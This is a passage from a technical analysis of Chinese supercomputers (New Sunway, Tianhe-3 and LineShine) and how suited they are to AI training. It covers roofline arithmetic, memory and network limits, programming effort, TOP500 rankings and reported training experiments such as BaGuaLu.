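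Another possibility is that 11.5 TFLOP/s is the chip's Linpack performance, not its peak speed. The Next Platform interprets NUDT's similar figure of 11.6 TFLOP/s as a Linpack result and puts the true peak at 12.87. That seems wrong, because a prototype with 1,024 MT-3000 chips had a peak of 11.88 PFLOP/s, or 11.6 TFLOP/s per chip. A calculation from the number of arithmetic units also gives about 11.1 TFLOP/s at NUDT's stated clock rate of 1.2 GHz, before counting the control cores and CPUs, which leaves little room for a much higher peak at that rate.

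A faster clock is the most likely explanation. Both the 11.5 and 11.6 figures are probably based on the original 1.2 GHz design, but *RATrain* gives 1.8 GHz for the chip it uses. If Tianhe-3 ran at about 1.5 GHz, 110,000 nodes would reach 1.6 EFLOP/s. A later upgrade is an unlikely explanation. Lockwood's *Tianhe-3* notes mention one in 2025, but the announcement they cite is about Tianhe Xingyi, the Guangzhou machine.

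If the FP16 speed is four times the FP64 speed, as the arithmetic units suggest, Tianhe-3 peaks at about 6.4 EFLOP/s in FP16. At 1.2 GHz and 110,000 nodes, it would peak at about 5.1 EFLOP/s. Either way, its peak is comparable to New Sunway's.

### The roofline calculation

A processor can be limited by its arithmetic or by its memory. The roofline model puts both limits into one formula:

P = min(P_peak, B × I)

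P is the highest speed a program can reach, P_peak is the chip's peak speed, and B is its memory bandwidth. I is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. P rises in proportion to I until I reaches P_peak divided by B, then stays at P_peak. Below that point, memory bandwidth limits the program's speed.

To reach its peak FP16 speed, the SW26010-Pro must do at least 180 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory (55.296 TFLOP/s ÷ 307.2 GB/s). Adding two lists takes one operation for every six bytes, so it would run at only 51 billion operations per second, less than 0.1% of peak. Multiplying two 6,000 × 6,000 matrices takes 2,000 operations per byte, far more than the 180 required.

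The table compares the two chips with three accelerators used for AI. The speeds for Nvidia's A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market, are from Lu and colleagues. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the peak speed of AMD's MI300X and an outside estimate for Huawei's Ascend 910B, because Huawei has never published that chip's specifications.

| Chip | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Corner (FLOP per byte) |
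|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro | 55 | 307 | 180 |
| MT-3000 | 65 | 120 (actual) | 540 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 1,935 | 161 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 400 | 1,600 | 250 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 5,300 | 247 |

The SW26010-Pro needs about as much arithmetic per byte as the A800 and less than the MI300X, so a program with enough arithmetic intensity to keep an MI300X busy has enough for the Sunway chip too. The common complaint that Sunway has too little bandwidth for its arithmetic applies to FP64 simulation, which usually has low arithmetic intensity, but mostly not to training.

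The complaint is more justified for the MT-3000. The Next Platform lists 204 GB/s of DDR4 bandwidth per cluster, but that is probably the total for the chip, since Lu and colleagues report only about 30 GB/s per cluster in practice. To reach peak speed, the chip must perform 540 floating-point operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, more than three times as many as the A800.

### How local memory changes the result

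The figure of 2,000 operations per byte assumes that each number is loaded from main memory only once. Large matrices do not fit on the chip, so a program must work on one tile of the result at a time and reload parts of the inputs for each tile. For a square tile with b rows and 16-bit inputs, the intensity is about b/2 FLOP per byte, however large the full matrices are. Reaching 180 FLOP per byte therefore requires a tile of 360 rows, which takes up about 520 KB if the chip keeps its running totals in FP32.

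That is twice the local memory of one Sunway computing core. If each core worked alone, it would have room for a tile of about 240 rows, which would limit the chip to two-thirds of its peak. But the 64 cores of a group have 16 MB between them, enough for a tile of 1,800 rows and an intensity of 900. The hardware is good enough if the cores share data, which the programmer has to arrange.

Lu and colleagues did the same calculation for the MT-3000. In FP32, the best tile that fits in the memory of a single control core and its 16 accelerator cores has only 11% of the intensity the chip needs to reach its peak. They then kept larger blocks in each cluster's shared memory and sent the same model weights to all 24 control cores at once. In their best test, which used FP16 and large matrices, a cluster reached 70% of its peak. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to DDR4 bandwidth. With smaller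 matrices, clusters reached a lower percentage of their peak.

### Bandwidth and the number of nodes

A New Sunway node is well balanced but small. An MI300X has 17 times its memory bandwidth and almost 24 times its FP16 speed. Operations with low arithmetic intensity, such as the optimizer's update, therefore take much longer on a New Sunway node. The system makes up for this with a huge number of nodes.

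Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer built for AI, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 766 nodes and a peak of 6.22 EFLOP/s in half precision (FP16), according to *ABCI 3.0* (2024). New Sunway has nearly the same FP16 peak, slightly more total memory bandwidth (about 33 million GB/s against 29 million) and about 12 times the memory. But it splits that compute, bandwidth and memory among 17 times as many processors.

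New Sunway's large number of nodes is a problem for training because adding tokens to a batch stops helping much beyond a certain size. A batch of 4 million tokens provides about 650 tokens for each GPU in ABCI 3.0, but only 37 for each node in New Sunway. When a node multiplies a large weight matrix by the data for 37 tokens, it does about 37 operations for each byte of weights it loads. Under the roofline model, the node can then reach at most about a fifth of its peak speed.

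Programmers can get around this by dividing the model's weights among a group of nodes and giving every node in the group the same tokens. With 64 nodes in a group, New Sunway would hold 1,680 copies of the model, and each copy would process about 2,400 tokens per step. Each node then has enough arithmetic to do, but the nodes have to exchange partial results in every layer, which shifts the problem from memory to the network. A developer could also use only part of the machine, which would be more efficient but slower.

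Memory capacity is less of a constraint. Parameters, gradients and optimizer data together take 16 bytes per parameter, so a New Sunway node can hold them for a 6-billion-parameter model, with no room left for intermediate results. On the MT-3000, *RATrain* counts only 20 GB per cluster as usable for training, enough for 1.25 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 56 clusters, or 14 chips, just to store this data.

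### New Sunway's oversubscribed network

New Sunway's nodes communicate through a fat-tree network, in which switches at the bottom connect groups of nodes and switches higher up connect the groups. In a full-bandwidth fat tree, such as ABCI 3.0's, every node can send data to a distant group as fast as to its neighbors. New Sunway's network is oversubscribed by 16 to 3, with 48 links going up for every 256 going down, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*. If all 256 nodes in a group send data out at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal bandwidth.

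How much this matters depends on the model. A dense model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients. Copies of the model inside a group can average their gradients first, and the group then sends nearly 280 GB to the rest of the machine. If each link carries 25 GB/s, the speed of a network adapter in ABCI 3.0, this takes about 0.23 seconds over 48 links. At an MFU of 40%, the arithmetic for a batch of 4 million tokens takes about 0.7 seconds, so a good program could overlap most of the exchange with the arithmetic.

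The mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters is much harder to train. Its 16 TB of training data fits in one group of 256 nodes, which has almost 25 TB of memory, so the heavy traffic between experts could stay inside the group. But the model has 2 TB of gradients, and exchanging them between groups would take about 3.3 seconds. The arithmetic would take only 0.3 seconds, because 32 billion parameters are active for each token, so the machine would be idle most of the time. Oversubscription makes the exchange about five times slower, but even with full bandwidth it would take 0.6 seconds, about twice as long as the arithmetic.

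Developers can reduce the delay by using much larger batches, so that the machine does more arithmetic between exchanges, or by spreading the experts over several groups, which reduces the gradient traffic but sends more tokens over the slow links. BaGuaLu's developers had to design around this network to build their system for training very large mixture-of-experts models on New Sunway. The actual link speed could differ from the 25 GB/s assumed here, which would change all the times in proportion.

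### What programmers have to write

Developers who train models on Nvidia GPUs usually write in PyTorch, a framework that turns short commands into kernels, the small routines that run on the accelerator. Nvidia and others have spent years tuning those kernels. Before the same program can run on a Sunway or Tianhe machine, somebody has to write kernels for every operation the model uses, including those in the backward pass.

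Fang and colleagues use a very simple example, adding two lists, to show how much work it takes to program the MT-3000. The accelerator has no operating system, so the program on the CPU has to open the device, load the compiled kernel, reserve memory, start a group of threads and wait for them. The kernel reserves three buffers in array memory, copies in a piece of each list, adds the pieces, copies the result out and repeats until it reaches the end. This takes about 30 lines, compared with one in PyTorch. A fast version would also load the next piece while adding the current one, a technique called double buffering.

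NUDT has made some of this easier. Its software includes a C compiler, a library of mathematical routines that experts wrote mostly in assembly language, and a version of OpenCL, an open standard for programming accelerators. But Lu and colleagues found the compiler's code for matrix multiplication too slow, so they wrote their own in assembly, choosing which instructions each unit should carry out in each cycle. Fast FP16 kernels raised the speed at which a 30-billion-parameter model generated text from 0.07 to 2.47 tokens per second. The whole system has about 10,000 lines of code, and it runs models but does not train them.

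Sunway programmers face similar work. They usually use MPI to pass messages between processes and Athread to program the computing cores inside each group. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) describes an existing engineering program that had to be restructured in this way before it could use the processor fully. For neural networks, programmers can use ready-made parts such as the swDNN library, and swCaffe brought Caffe, an early training framework, to TaihuLight. But frameworks and models change quickly, so a port needs constant maintenance.

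A chip must also be fast at operations other than matrix multiplication. The flame simulation uses neural networks in place of some of its chemistry. Switching them to FP16 made their matrix multiplications 4.24 times faster on New Sunway but cut their total running time by only 29%. Most of the remaining time went into GeLU, a function that many language models also apply between layers. GeLU involves a hyperbolic tangent, and the Sunway chip has no special circuits for such functions, so the developers used a table of precomputed values instead. After further tuning, the networks ran at 40% of peak speed, almost seven times as fast as at the start. That is a respectable result, but the team tuned a few small networks by hand, and only for the forward pass.

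Researchers may choose to train elsewhere. *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, the study of reactor steel, trained its neural network with PyTorch on a single Nvidia A100, then ran it on both Tianhe-3 and New Sunway. The network was small enough for one GPU, so this does not prove that the Chinese machines were incapable of training it, but it does suggest that porting the training code was not worth the effort.

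AI models could eventually write many of the missing kernels. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the Wuxi and Shenzhen centers, tested nine language models on writing 20 common kernels for TaihuLight's older processor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced working code on the first attempt 48% of the time, and four of the nine never succeeded, even with five attempts. The study attributes these results to the processor's unusual design and the lack of public documentation and example code. Newer models are probably better at this, and a center could also give a model its internal manuals.

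## LineShine in Shenzhen and what its first place in the rankings shows

LineShine avoids some of the problems that make Sunway and Tianhe machines hard to program. Its processor, the LX2, uses the Arm instruction set, as most phones and many servers do, and has much faster memory than the older chips in those machines. The Shenzhen center and its cloud arm began developing LineShine in 2023, according to Dongarra, the American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500 list.

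### The results of June and November 2026

LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place in June with 2.198 EFLOP/s on HPL, 21% ahead of El Capitan, the US nuclear weapons laboratories' largest machine. It kept first place in November with the same result, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The table gives its June scores on three benchmarks, from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

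| Machine | HPL (EFLOP/s) | HPCG (PFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 |

The HPL run used 13,789,440 cores. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a brain-simulation paper co-written by LineShine's chief designer, reports that the machine has 22,680 nodes of 608 cores each. That gives the same total, so the run used the whole machine.

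HPL solves a system of n equations with n unknowns, in which every unknown appears in every equation. The computer subtracts multiples of some equations from others until one equation has a single unknown left, then works backwards to find the rest. This takes about 2n³/3 operations, nearly all of them in large matrix multiplications. For LineShine n was 37,647,359, so the job took

(2/3) × (3.76 × 10^7)³ ≈ 3.6 × 10^22 operations

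or about four and a half hours at the measured speed. Training the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 180 times as many operations, though at lower precision.

HPCG also solves a system of equations, but each equation involves only a few unknowns. The equations resemble those for heat spreading through a block, where the temperature at each point depends only on the points next to it. The computer starts with a guess and improves it over many rounds. In each round it reads the entire matrix from memory and does about two operations for each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, ranks ninth on HPL but third on HPCG because its memory is unusually fast relative to its arithmetic speed.

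### The LX2 processor

Each LineShine node has two LX2 processors. An LX2 has 304 cores on two dies, running at 1.55 GHz. It has two kinds of memory:

| Memory | Size per processor | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory inside the processor package | 32 GB | About 4 TB/s |
| DDR5 outside the package | 256 GB | About 0.24 TB/s |

The DDR5 bandwidth figure comes from *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026), an earthquake-simulation study. The study lists a much larger DDR capacity than other descriptions of the LX2, so its bandwidth figure may be for a different configuration.

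Most descriptions call the fast memory HBM, the stacked memory that AI accelerators use. In *TOP500 at ISC’26*, Cozma (2026) thinks it is probably not conventional HBM and could have been developed in China.

The fast memory explains LineShine's HPCG score. Together, the processors can read about 181 million GB/s from memory, six times as much as ABCI 3.0. A typical sparse matrix takes up 12 bytes per entry (8 for the value and 4 for its position), so the machine does about one operation for every six bytes it reads. By the roofline formula, it can reach at most 30 PFLOP/s on this kind of work, and it reached 22.

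It is unclear who makes the LX2. Tom's Hardware notes that the center names no vendor, but that the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research attributes the chip to Huawei and a pilot version of LineShine reportedly ran on Huawei servers. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC the obvious candidate to manufacture the chip. The timing supports this, because development began after the October 2022 rule on foreign foundries.

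### How an outer-product instruction works

Every LX2 core has a vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, and a matrix unit, which computes outer products. The outer product of two lists multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second. For example, the outer product of (2, 3) and (5, 7) has 10 and 14 in the top row and 15 and 21 in the bottom row.

A core can build up a whole matrix multiplication this way:

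1. It loads the first column of the left matrix and the first row of the right matrix.
2. It computes their outer product and adds it to a square of running totals, called a tile.
3. It does the same with the second column and second row, and so on to the end.

The tile then holds the finished product. For large matrices, the core does this for one block of the result at a time.

In FP64, each list on the LX2 has eight numbers, so one instruction takes 16 inputs and performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An ordinary vector instruction multiplies the same two lists pair by pair, so it performs only eight multiplications. The tile also stays inside the core, so the running totals don't have to be moved to memory and back.

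The LX2's published FP64 peak matches one such instruction per core per cycle:

304 cores × 1.55 × 10^9 cycles per second × 128 operations ≈ 60.3 TFLOP/s

*Matrix-PIC* (2026), a study that used an LX2 pilot system for particle simulations, puts the matrix unit's FP64 peak at about four times the vector unit's. A program that can't use outer products is therefore limited to about 15 TFLOP/s per processor.

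Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers uses the matrix unit inefficiently, because only one column of the tile contributes to the result. In *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a small neural network by processing eight neighboring atoms at a time. Training a language model suits the matrix unit better because it multiplies the same weights by many tokens at once.

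### Avoiding copies to a separate GPU

In many supercomputers, the CPU and the GPU have separate memories, and a program copies data between them over a fairly slow link. CNIS, another Chinese exascale machine, has a 64 GB/s link between its processors and accelerators, according to *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which describes training a scientific model on both CNIS and LineShine. Copying 32 GB over that link takes half a second. An LX2 can read its entire 32 GB of fast memory in 8 milliseconds, and its vector and matrix units work on the same data without copying it between them.

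This helps most when a program keeps switching between ordinary code and matrix arithmetic, as a weather model does if it uses a neural network to simulate clouds. It helps much less in training a language model, because the parameters can stay in the GPU's memory for the whole run.

The LX2 has to move data between its fast and slow memory. A dedicated copying engine can do this while the cores calculate, and the fast memory can also work as an automatic cache. The HPL run shows that this works well for large matrix multiplications. LineShine reached 80% of its peak with a matrix of about 11.3 petabytes, nearly eight times its total fast memory.

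Machines with GPUs can also avoid the copying. El Capitan's MI300A chips do this by combining CPU and GPU cores in one package with shared memory. The GPU cores provide more than 99% of that machine's speed, according to Dongarra's slides for a course at Argonne National Laboratory (2026).

### Speed in the formats used for AI

Dongarra's figures give these peak speeds:

| Format | One processor (10^12 operations per second) | Whole machine (10^18 operations per second) |
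|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 | 2.7 |
| FP32 | 120.6 | 5.4 |
| FP16 | 241.2 | 11 |
| BF16 | Not given | Not given |
| INT8 (8-bit integers) | 960 | 40.2 |

The LX2 supports BF16, which many developers prefer for training, but Dongarra gives no speed for it. The two INT8 figures don't quite agree, because 45,360 processors at the stated speed would reach 43.5 × 10^18 operations per second.

LineShine's peak of 11 EFLOP/s in FP16 is nearly twice that of New Sunway and about equal to that of 10,800 Nvidia H200 GPUs, the type used in ABCI 3.0. Training the 70-billion-parameter example model would take the whole machine about 17 days at an MFU of 40%, or 66 days at 10%.

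The memory and network are also better suited to training than New Sunway's. To reach its peak speed, an LX2 needs about 60 FP16 operations for each byte it reads from fast memory, compared with 180 for the SW26010-Pro. A batch of 4 million tokens gives each LX2 about 88 tokens, which allows about 88 operations per byte of weights, more than the 60 it needs. Each node can send 200 GB/s, eight times the speed assumed earlier for New Sunway. Traffic across the whole machine may be slower. Dongarra gives a bandwidth of at least 3.5 petabits per second between the two halves of the machine, but full speed for every node would require about 18.

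HPL-MxP is the closest of the three benchmarks to AI training. It solves the same kind of system as HPL, but does most of the arithmetic in a shorter format such as FP16 and then refines the answer until it is as accurate as an FP64 result. LineShine came fourth on it in June, with less than half of El Capitan's score. LineShine's HPL-MxP score was 3.6 times its HPL score, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan.

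LineShine's HPL-MxP score of 7.92 EFLOP/s is 72% of its FP16 peak, so the software used the hardware well. Its low ranking on that benchmark comes from the processor, which is only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. But a high HPL-MxP score doesn't guarantee fast training, because the benchmark leaves out the optimizer and the smaller operations between a model's layers. Those smaller operations slowed down the neural networks on New Sunway.

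### Do supercomputers still need GPUs?

In June 2026 Dongarra and two other prominent supercomputing researchers, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka, submitted a short paper, "Do We Still Need GPUs?", to a computing journal. A longer July version covers CPUs with matrix units, using evidence from Fugaku and the LX2, according to the references in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

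Dongarra's report on LineShine argues for such CPUs because scientific programs increasingly mix simulation with AI, and a processor that does both can keep all the work in one place. Programmers can also rewrite many calculations as matrix multiplications. On the LX2, this made stencil calculations, which update each point on a grid from its neighbors, run up to 4.1 times as fast as they did with the compiler's automatic vectorization.

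Matsuoka used to be skeptical of matrix units. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), by Matsuoka's team, estimated that the units would raise the scientific output of existing supercomputers by only about 10%, because most programs spend little time on matrix multiplication. If a program spends 12% of its time on matrix multiplication, making that part four times as fast shortens the whole run by 9%. The case for matrix-equipped CPUs therefore depends on how many other calculations programmers can rewrite as matrix multiplication.

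Chipmakers are adding matrix units to CPUs. Intel's server processors already have them, and an industry group has published a specification for a second type (Lam and Nockert, 2026, *Is x86 ready to ACE it?*). It is less clear whether such CPUs can replace GPUs for training, and there are four main objections.

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and performs 52 billion FP64 operations per second per watt, compared with El Capitan's 61 billion. The LineShine figure comes from the least strict of the TOP500's three measurement methods. The gap is much wider at low precision, where El Capitan does three times as much work per watt if both machines draw about as much power on HPL-MxP as on HPL. This puts LineShine at a serious disadvantage for training runs that last months.

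Dongarra gives no price for LineShine, but the number of chips is a rough guide to its cost. It has 45,360 LX2 processors. Going by the outside estimate of its speed, about 27,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators would have the same FP16 peak. If advanced manufacturing capacity is scarce in China, making LX2s for AI alone is an inefficient use of it. They make more sense for a center that also needs FP64, since they serve both purposes.

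An LX2 has 32 GB of fast memory, while an H200 has 141 GB. LineShine partly makes up for this by having many more processors, with about 1.45 petabytes in total, roughly the same amount per unit of FP16 speed as ABCI 3.0. But a developer has to divide a model among more processors, which means more communication between them.

LineShine runs PyTorch and standard mathematical libraries, so developers start with much more than they would on Sunway or Tianhe, but good performance still takes work. Dongarra reports that specially written code for attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another, ran 13.6 times as fast on average as the best earlier version. A straightforward port can therefore be much slower than specialized code. Chen and colleagues had to manage 16 separate memory regions per node, and their finished program ran at about 2% of the FP64 peak.

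The opposite approach is to run simulations on AI chips. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that GPUs can produce FP64 results by splitting each number into several pieces, multiplying the pieces in an 8-bit format and combining the results. The paper acknowledges that the overhead of the splitting step is still an open question. If the method works broadly, a center could buy accelerators for AI and use them for simulation too, which would remove much of the reason for building a machine like LineShine.

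LineShine could train a large model with its CPUs, but accelerators would be better for that work alone because they would use less power and fewer chips. The Shenzhen center has fewer options than most buyers, though, because its 2021 addition to the US Entity List makes it nearly impossible to buy American GPUs legally.

### Why China stopped submitting its largest machines

In November 2019 China had 227 systems on the TOP500 list and the United States had 118, according to a TOP500 release reprinted by CDRinfo. By June 2026 China had 30, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and in November it had 18.

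Sources disagree about when the submissions stopped. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates the last Chinese HPL result before LineShine to 2019, and Tom's Hardware puts the change around 2021. The Express Tribune (2026) calls LineShine the country's first listing in three years, which would put the previous one in 2023. The national centers probably stopped first and owners of smaller systems later.

China doesn't appear to have given an official reason. The most common explanation, US export controls, is plausible. A TOP500 entry usually reveals a machine's processor, network, size and power use. The 2015 US export-control listings had cited two former record-holders, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. A new record would have drawn attention to suppliers that could still buy American technology.

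Publicity was less risky by 2026 because the Shenzhen center was already listed and LineShine's processor and network are Chinese designs. The center could also withhold the most sensitive information, since a TOP500 entry doesn't have to include the chip's designer or manufacturer. Experts told the Express Tribune that the result may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

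The chance to take first place can't fully explain why LineShine was submitted. Kahaner's 2021 figure for Tianhe-3, 1.3 EFLOP/s on HPL, would have put it far ahead of Fugaku, which then led the list at 0.442 EFLOP/s, but nobody submitted it. The older exascale machines did not follow LineShine onto the list either. TOP500 (2026) noted in November that no other big Chinese system had been reported, so only one center has returned to the rankings so far.

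### Why the ranking can't measure a country's AI compute

The TOP500 includes only machines whose owners choose to submit a result, so it doesn't measure a country's total computing capacity. The number of Chinese systems on the list fell by more than 90% between 2019 and 2026, even though China built several exascale machines in that period.

Many of the largest AI clusters are missing too. Cozma gives the example of Colossus 2, owned by the American company xAI, which has more than 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. About one-fiftieth as many H200s, an older Nvidia model, would match LineShine's FP16 peak. An AI company gains little from stopping a cluster for several hours to run an FP64 benchmark that is irrelevant to its business.

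Even a complete list would rank machines by their FP64 speed on the HPL benchmark, which is a poor guide to how fast they train AI models. Chip designers have been giving up FP64 performance to make room for more low-precision arithmetic, so a new AI cluster can rank well below an older scientific machine that is much slower at training. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, was 24.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP as on HPL, while LineShine was 3.6 times as fast. At those ratios, two machines with the same HPL score would differ almost sevenfold on HPL-MxP.

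## Training and inference experiments on the centers' machines and similar hardware

Since 2022, several teams have trained or run AI models on the centers' machines or similar hardware and published the speeds they reached. These speeds are a better guide to AI capacity than peak figures or rankings because they include the time that real AI software loses to memory access and network communication. But most of the experiments were short, and a short run can reach a high speed without producing a usable model.

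### Scaling tests and completed training runs

In a scaling test, developers run a model for a limited number of steps on different numbers of processors and measure how the speed changes. The test usually takes minutes or hours. It shows whether the software works at those scales and how much of the machine's peak speed it uses. It doesn't show that the model has learned anything, because matrix multiplication takes the same time whether or not the values in the matrices are useful.

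A completed training run lasts until the model has processed all the data its developers planned to use, which takes weeks or months for a large language model. Over that time, developers face problems that a short test run avoids. For example, if each node of a 96,000-node machine failed once in ten years, the machine would lose a node about every 55 minutes. The software therefore has to save its progress regularly and restart from the last saved copy after a failure. Training can also become unstable after many thousands of steps. Once the run is complete, the developers test the model on problems it has not seen before.

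Other people can use a trained model only if its developers release the parameters or offer it as a service, and even then they may not find it good enough. China Telecom, for example, has released its TeleChat3 models, but that doesn't prove that many people use them. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how the developers trained mixture-of-experts models with up to about a trillion parameters on clusters of Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

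### BaGuaLu on New Sunway

The largest known AI training experiment on New Sunway used BaGuaLu, training software that divides a model among many nodes and coordinates them. Researchers led by Tsinghua University presented BaGuaLu in April 2022 and described it as the first work aimed at training "brain scale" models on an entire exascale supercomputer. They used 96,000 nodes, or about 37.4 million cores.

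The models had a mixture-of-experts design. BaGuaLu spread the experts over the nodes, which avoided most of the gradient traffic but required sending more tokens across the network. The layers that process every token are much smaller, so many nodes could keep their own copies and train them on different data.

BaGuaLu also used mixed precision, with FP16 for much of the matrix multiplication and FP32 for the more sensitive steps. It reached just over 1 EFLOP/s with a 14.5-trillion-parameter model, about 19% of the 96,000 processors' combined FP16 peak of 5.3 EFLOP/s.

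*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* describes a later experiment on New Sunway, a flame simulation that reached 1.18 EFLOP/s, or 21.8% of peak, on 98,304 nodes with a mixture of FP16 and FP32. Its neural networks were already trained, so the machine ran only the forward pass. The earlier program was very different but reached a similar share of peak, which suggests that about a fifth of peak is realistic when neural networks use nearly all of the machine.

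BaGuaLu's developers also reported that their system could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, comparable to the number of synapses in a human brain. This figure mainly reflects the machine's memory capacity. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model needs 2.8 petabytes, or 29 GB of the 96 GB on each node. The 14.5-trillion-parameter model needs only 2.4 GB per node. The larger model has 12 times as many parameters but would need hardly any more arithmetic if each token still went to the same number of experts.

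Press coverage made the 174-trillion-parameter model sound like a finished product. Tom's Hardware reported in *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* that Chinese scientists had trained the model and that it could be useful for anything from autonomous vehicles to scientific research. Parameter counts were already a poor guide to computing power. In 2021, Alibaba researchers had pretrained a 10-trillion-parameter model in 10 days on only 512 GPUs.

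BaGuaLu was an exceptionally large scaling test. Its headline results are a speed and two model sizes, with no token total or score on a standard test, so they are not enough to count it as a completed training run. The team also does not appear to have released a finished 14.5-trillion-parameter model.

There is also some doubt about how well BaGuaLu's models would have learned. In a mixture-of-experts model, the routing network sends some experts far more tokens than others, so the nodes holding the popular experts work while the rest wait. BaGuaLu evened out the load by redistributing the data among the experts, which sent some tokens to experts that suited them less well. *TA-MoE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a competing method, says this damages accuracy. It makes the criticism in a single sentence and does not include BaGuaLu in its own comparisons, so the size of the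 damage is unclear.

The speed was still impressive for 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which required about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs by the 6ND formula. At 1 EFLOP/s, that would take less than four days. A dense model such as GPT-3 would have run at a different speed, and porting it would have taken a lot of work, but New Sunway clearly had enough arithmetic capacity to train a large language model of that period.

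### Models of atomic forces on LineShine and CNIS

A 2026 experiment included scaling tests and a completed training run for the smallest of three models. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes the models, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Chemists usually calculate these with density functional theory, an accurate but slow approximation of quantum mechanics. A trained model gives similar answers about 100 times faster. Lu Yutong, the director of the Shenzhen center, co-authored the study.

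The training data consisted of 473 million arrangements of atoms, including molecules, crystals and catalyst surfaces. Physics requires the force on an atom to match the change in energy when the atom moves:

F_i = −∂E/∂X_i

F_i is the force on atom i, E is the predicted energy of the whole group and X_i is the atom's position. Calculating forces from the energy makes a training step longer than in a language model. The machine first predicts the energy in a forward pass, then runs a backward pass to obtain the forces. It compares both with the correct values and runs two more backward passes, one to trace the force error back to the parameters and one to trace the energy error. The extra derivatives roughly double the computation and memory required. The developers also needed FP32 for most of the calculation, because errors in the forces would make later simulations unstable.

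The mixture-of-experts models designed for the study have 1.09, 2.47 and 11.5 billion parameters, of which 0.19, 0.56 and 2.89 billion are active. The scaling tests ran on LineShine and on a system called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerator cards each, or 45,056 cards. In the study, 20,480 nodes are described as the full LineShine machine, but Feng and colleagues report 22,680 nodes, so the test probably used about 90% of the machine.

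The table gives the results for the largest model. Efficiency is the speed per node on the full machine relative to the speed per node on about an eighth of it.

| Measure | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors used | 40,960 | 45,056 |
| Training speed in FP32 | 1.20 EFLOP/s | 1.05 EFLOP/s |
| Share of FP32 peak | 24% | 36% |
| Speed including start-up | 1.03 EFLOP/s | 0.76 EFLOP/s |
| Efficiency with a growing batch | 90% | 94% |
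| Efficiency with a fixed batch | 51% | 54% |

The two efficiency figures differ because the tests handled batch size differently. In the growing-batch test, the developers gave a machine eight times as large about eight times as much data per step, so each processor stayed equally busy. With a fixed batch, each processor had less work, its matrices shrank and communication took up more of the time, which wasted half of the added computing power. A developer who can't usefully enlarge the batch will get efficiency closer to 50% than to 90%.

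In a trial on 1% of the data, increasing the batch size from 512 to 4,096 arrangements raised the model's final energy error by less than 10%. The speed tests used batches of up to about 4,000 on CNIS and 15,000 on LineShine. LineShine's record speed therefore depended on batches almost four times as large as the 4,096 in that trial, and the model might learn less from each pass through the data at that size.

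Both machines needed a lot of tuning. On an eighth of LineShine, the developers cut the time per step for the largest model from 40.7 seconds to 8.1. The LX2 has eight memory regions with 38 cores each. In each region, they assigned 32 cores to calculation, five to communication and one to the operating system. They also used the chip's copying engine to bring the next layer's data into fast memory while the cores worked on the current one. On CNIS, the standard GPU software already handled some of this, and tuning cut the time per step from 7.7 seconds to 2.7.

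The speed tests for the largest model lasted 1,000 steps. The speeds and start-up times imply that the LineShine test took about 2.9 hours, including 24 minutes of start-up, and the CNIS test took about 65 minutes, including 18 minutes of start-up. The LineShine test performed roughly 1.1 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 0.2% of what is needed to train the 70-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example.

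Only the 1.09-billion-parameter model completed its training. Its developers compared it with three leading models on 20 measures of accuracy, and it was best or tied for best on eight. Its error on the relative energies of different forms of ice, for example, was less than half that of the next-best model. At least one competitor did better on other measures, including several for small molecules and metal-organic frameworks. The model is useful for science but has far fewer parameters than a large language model.

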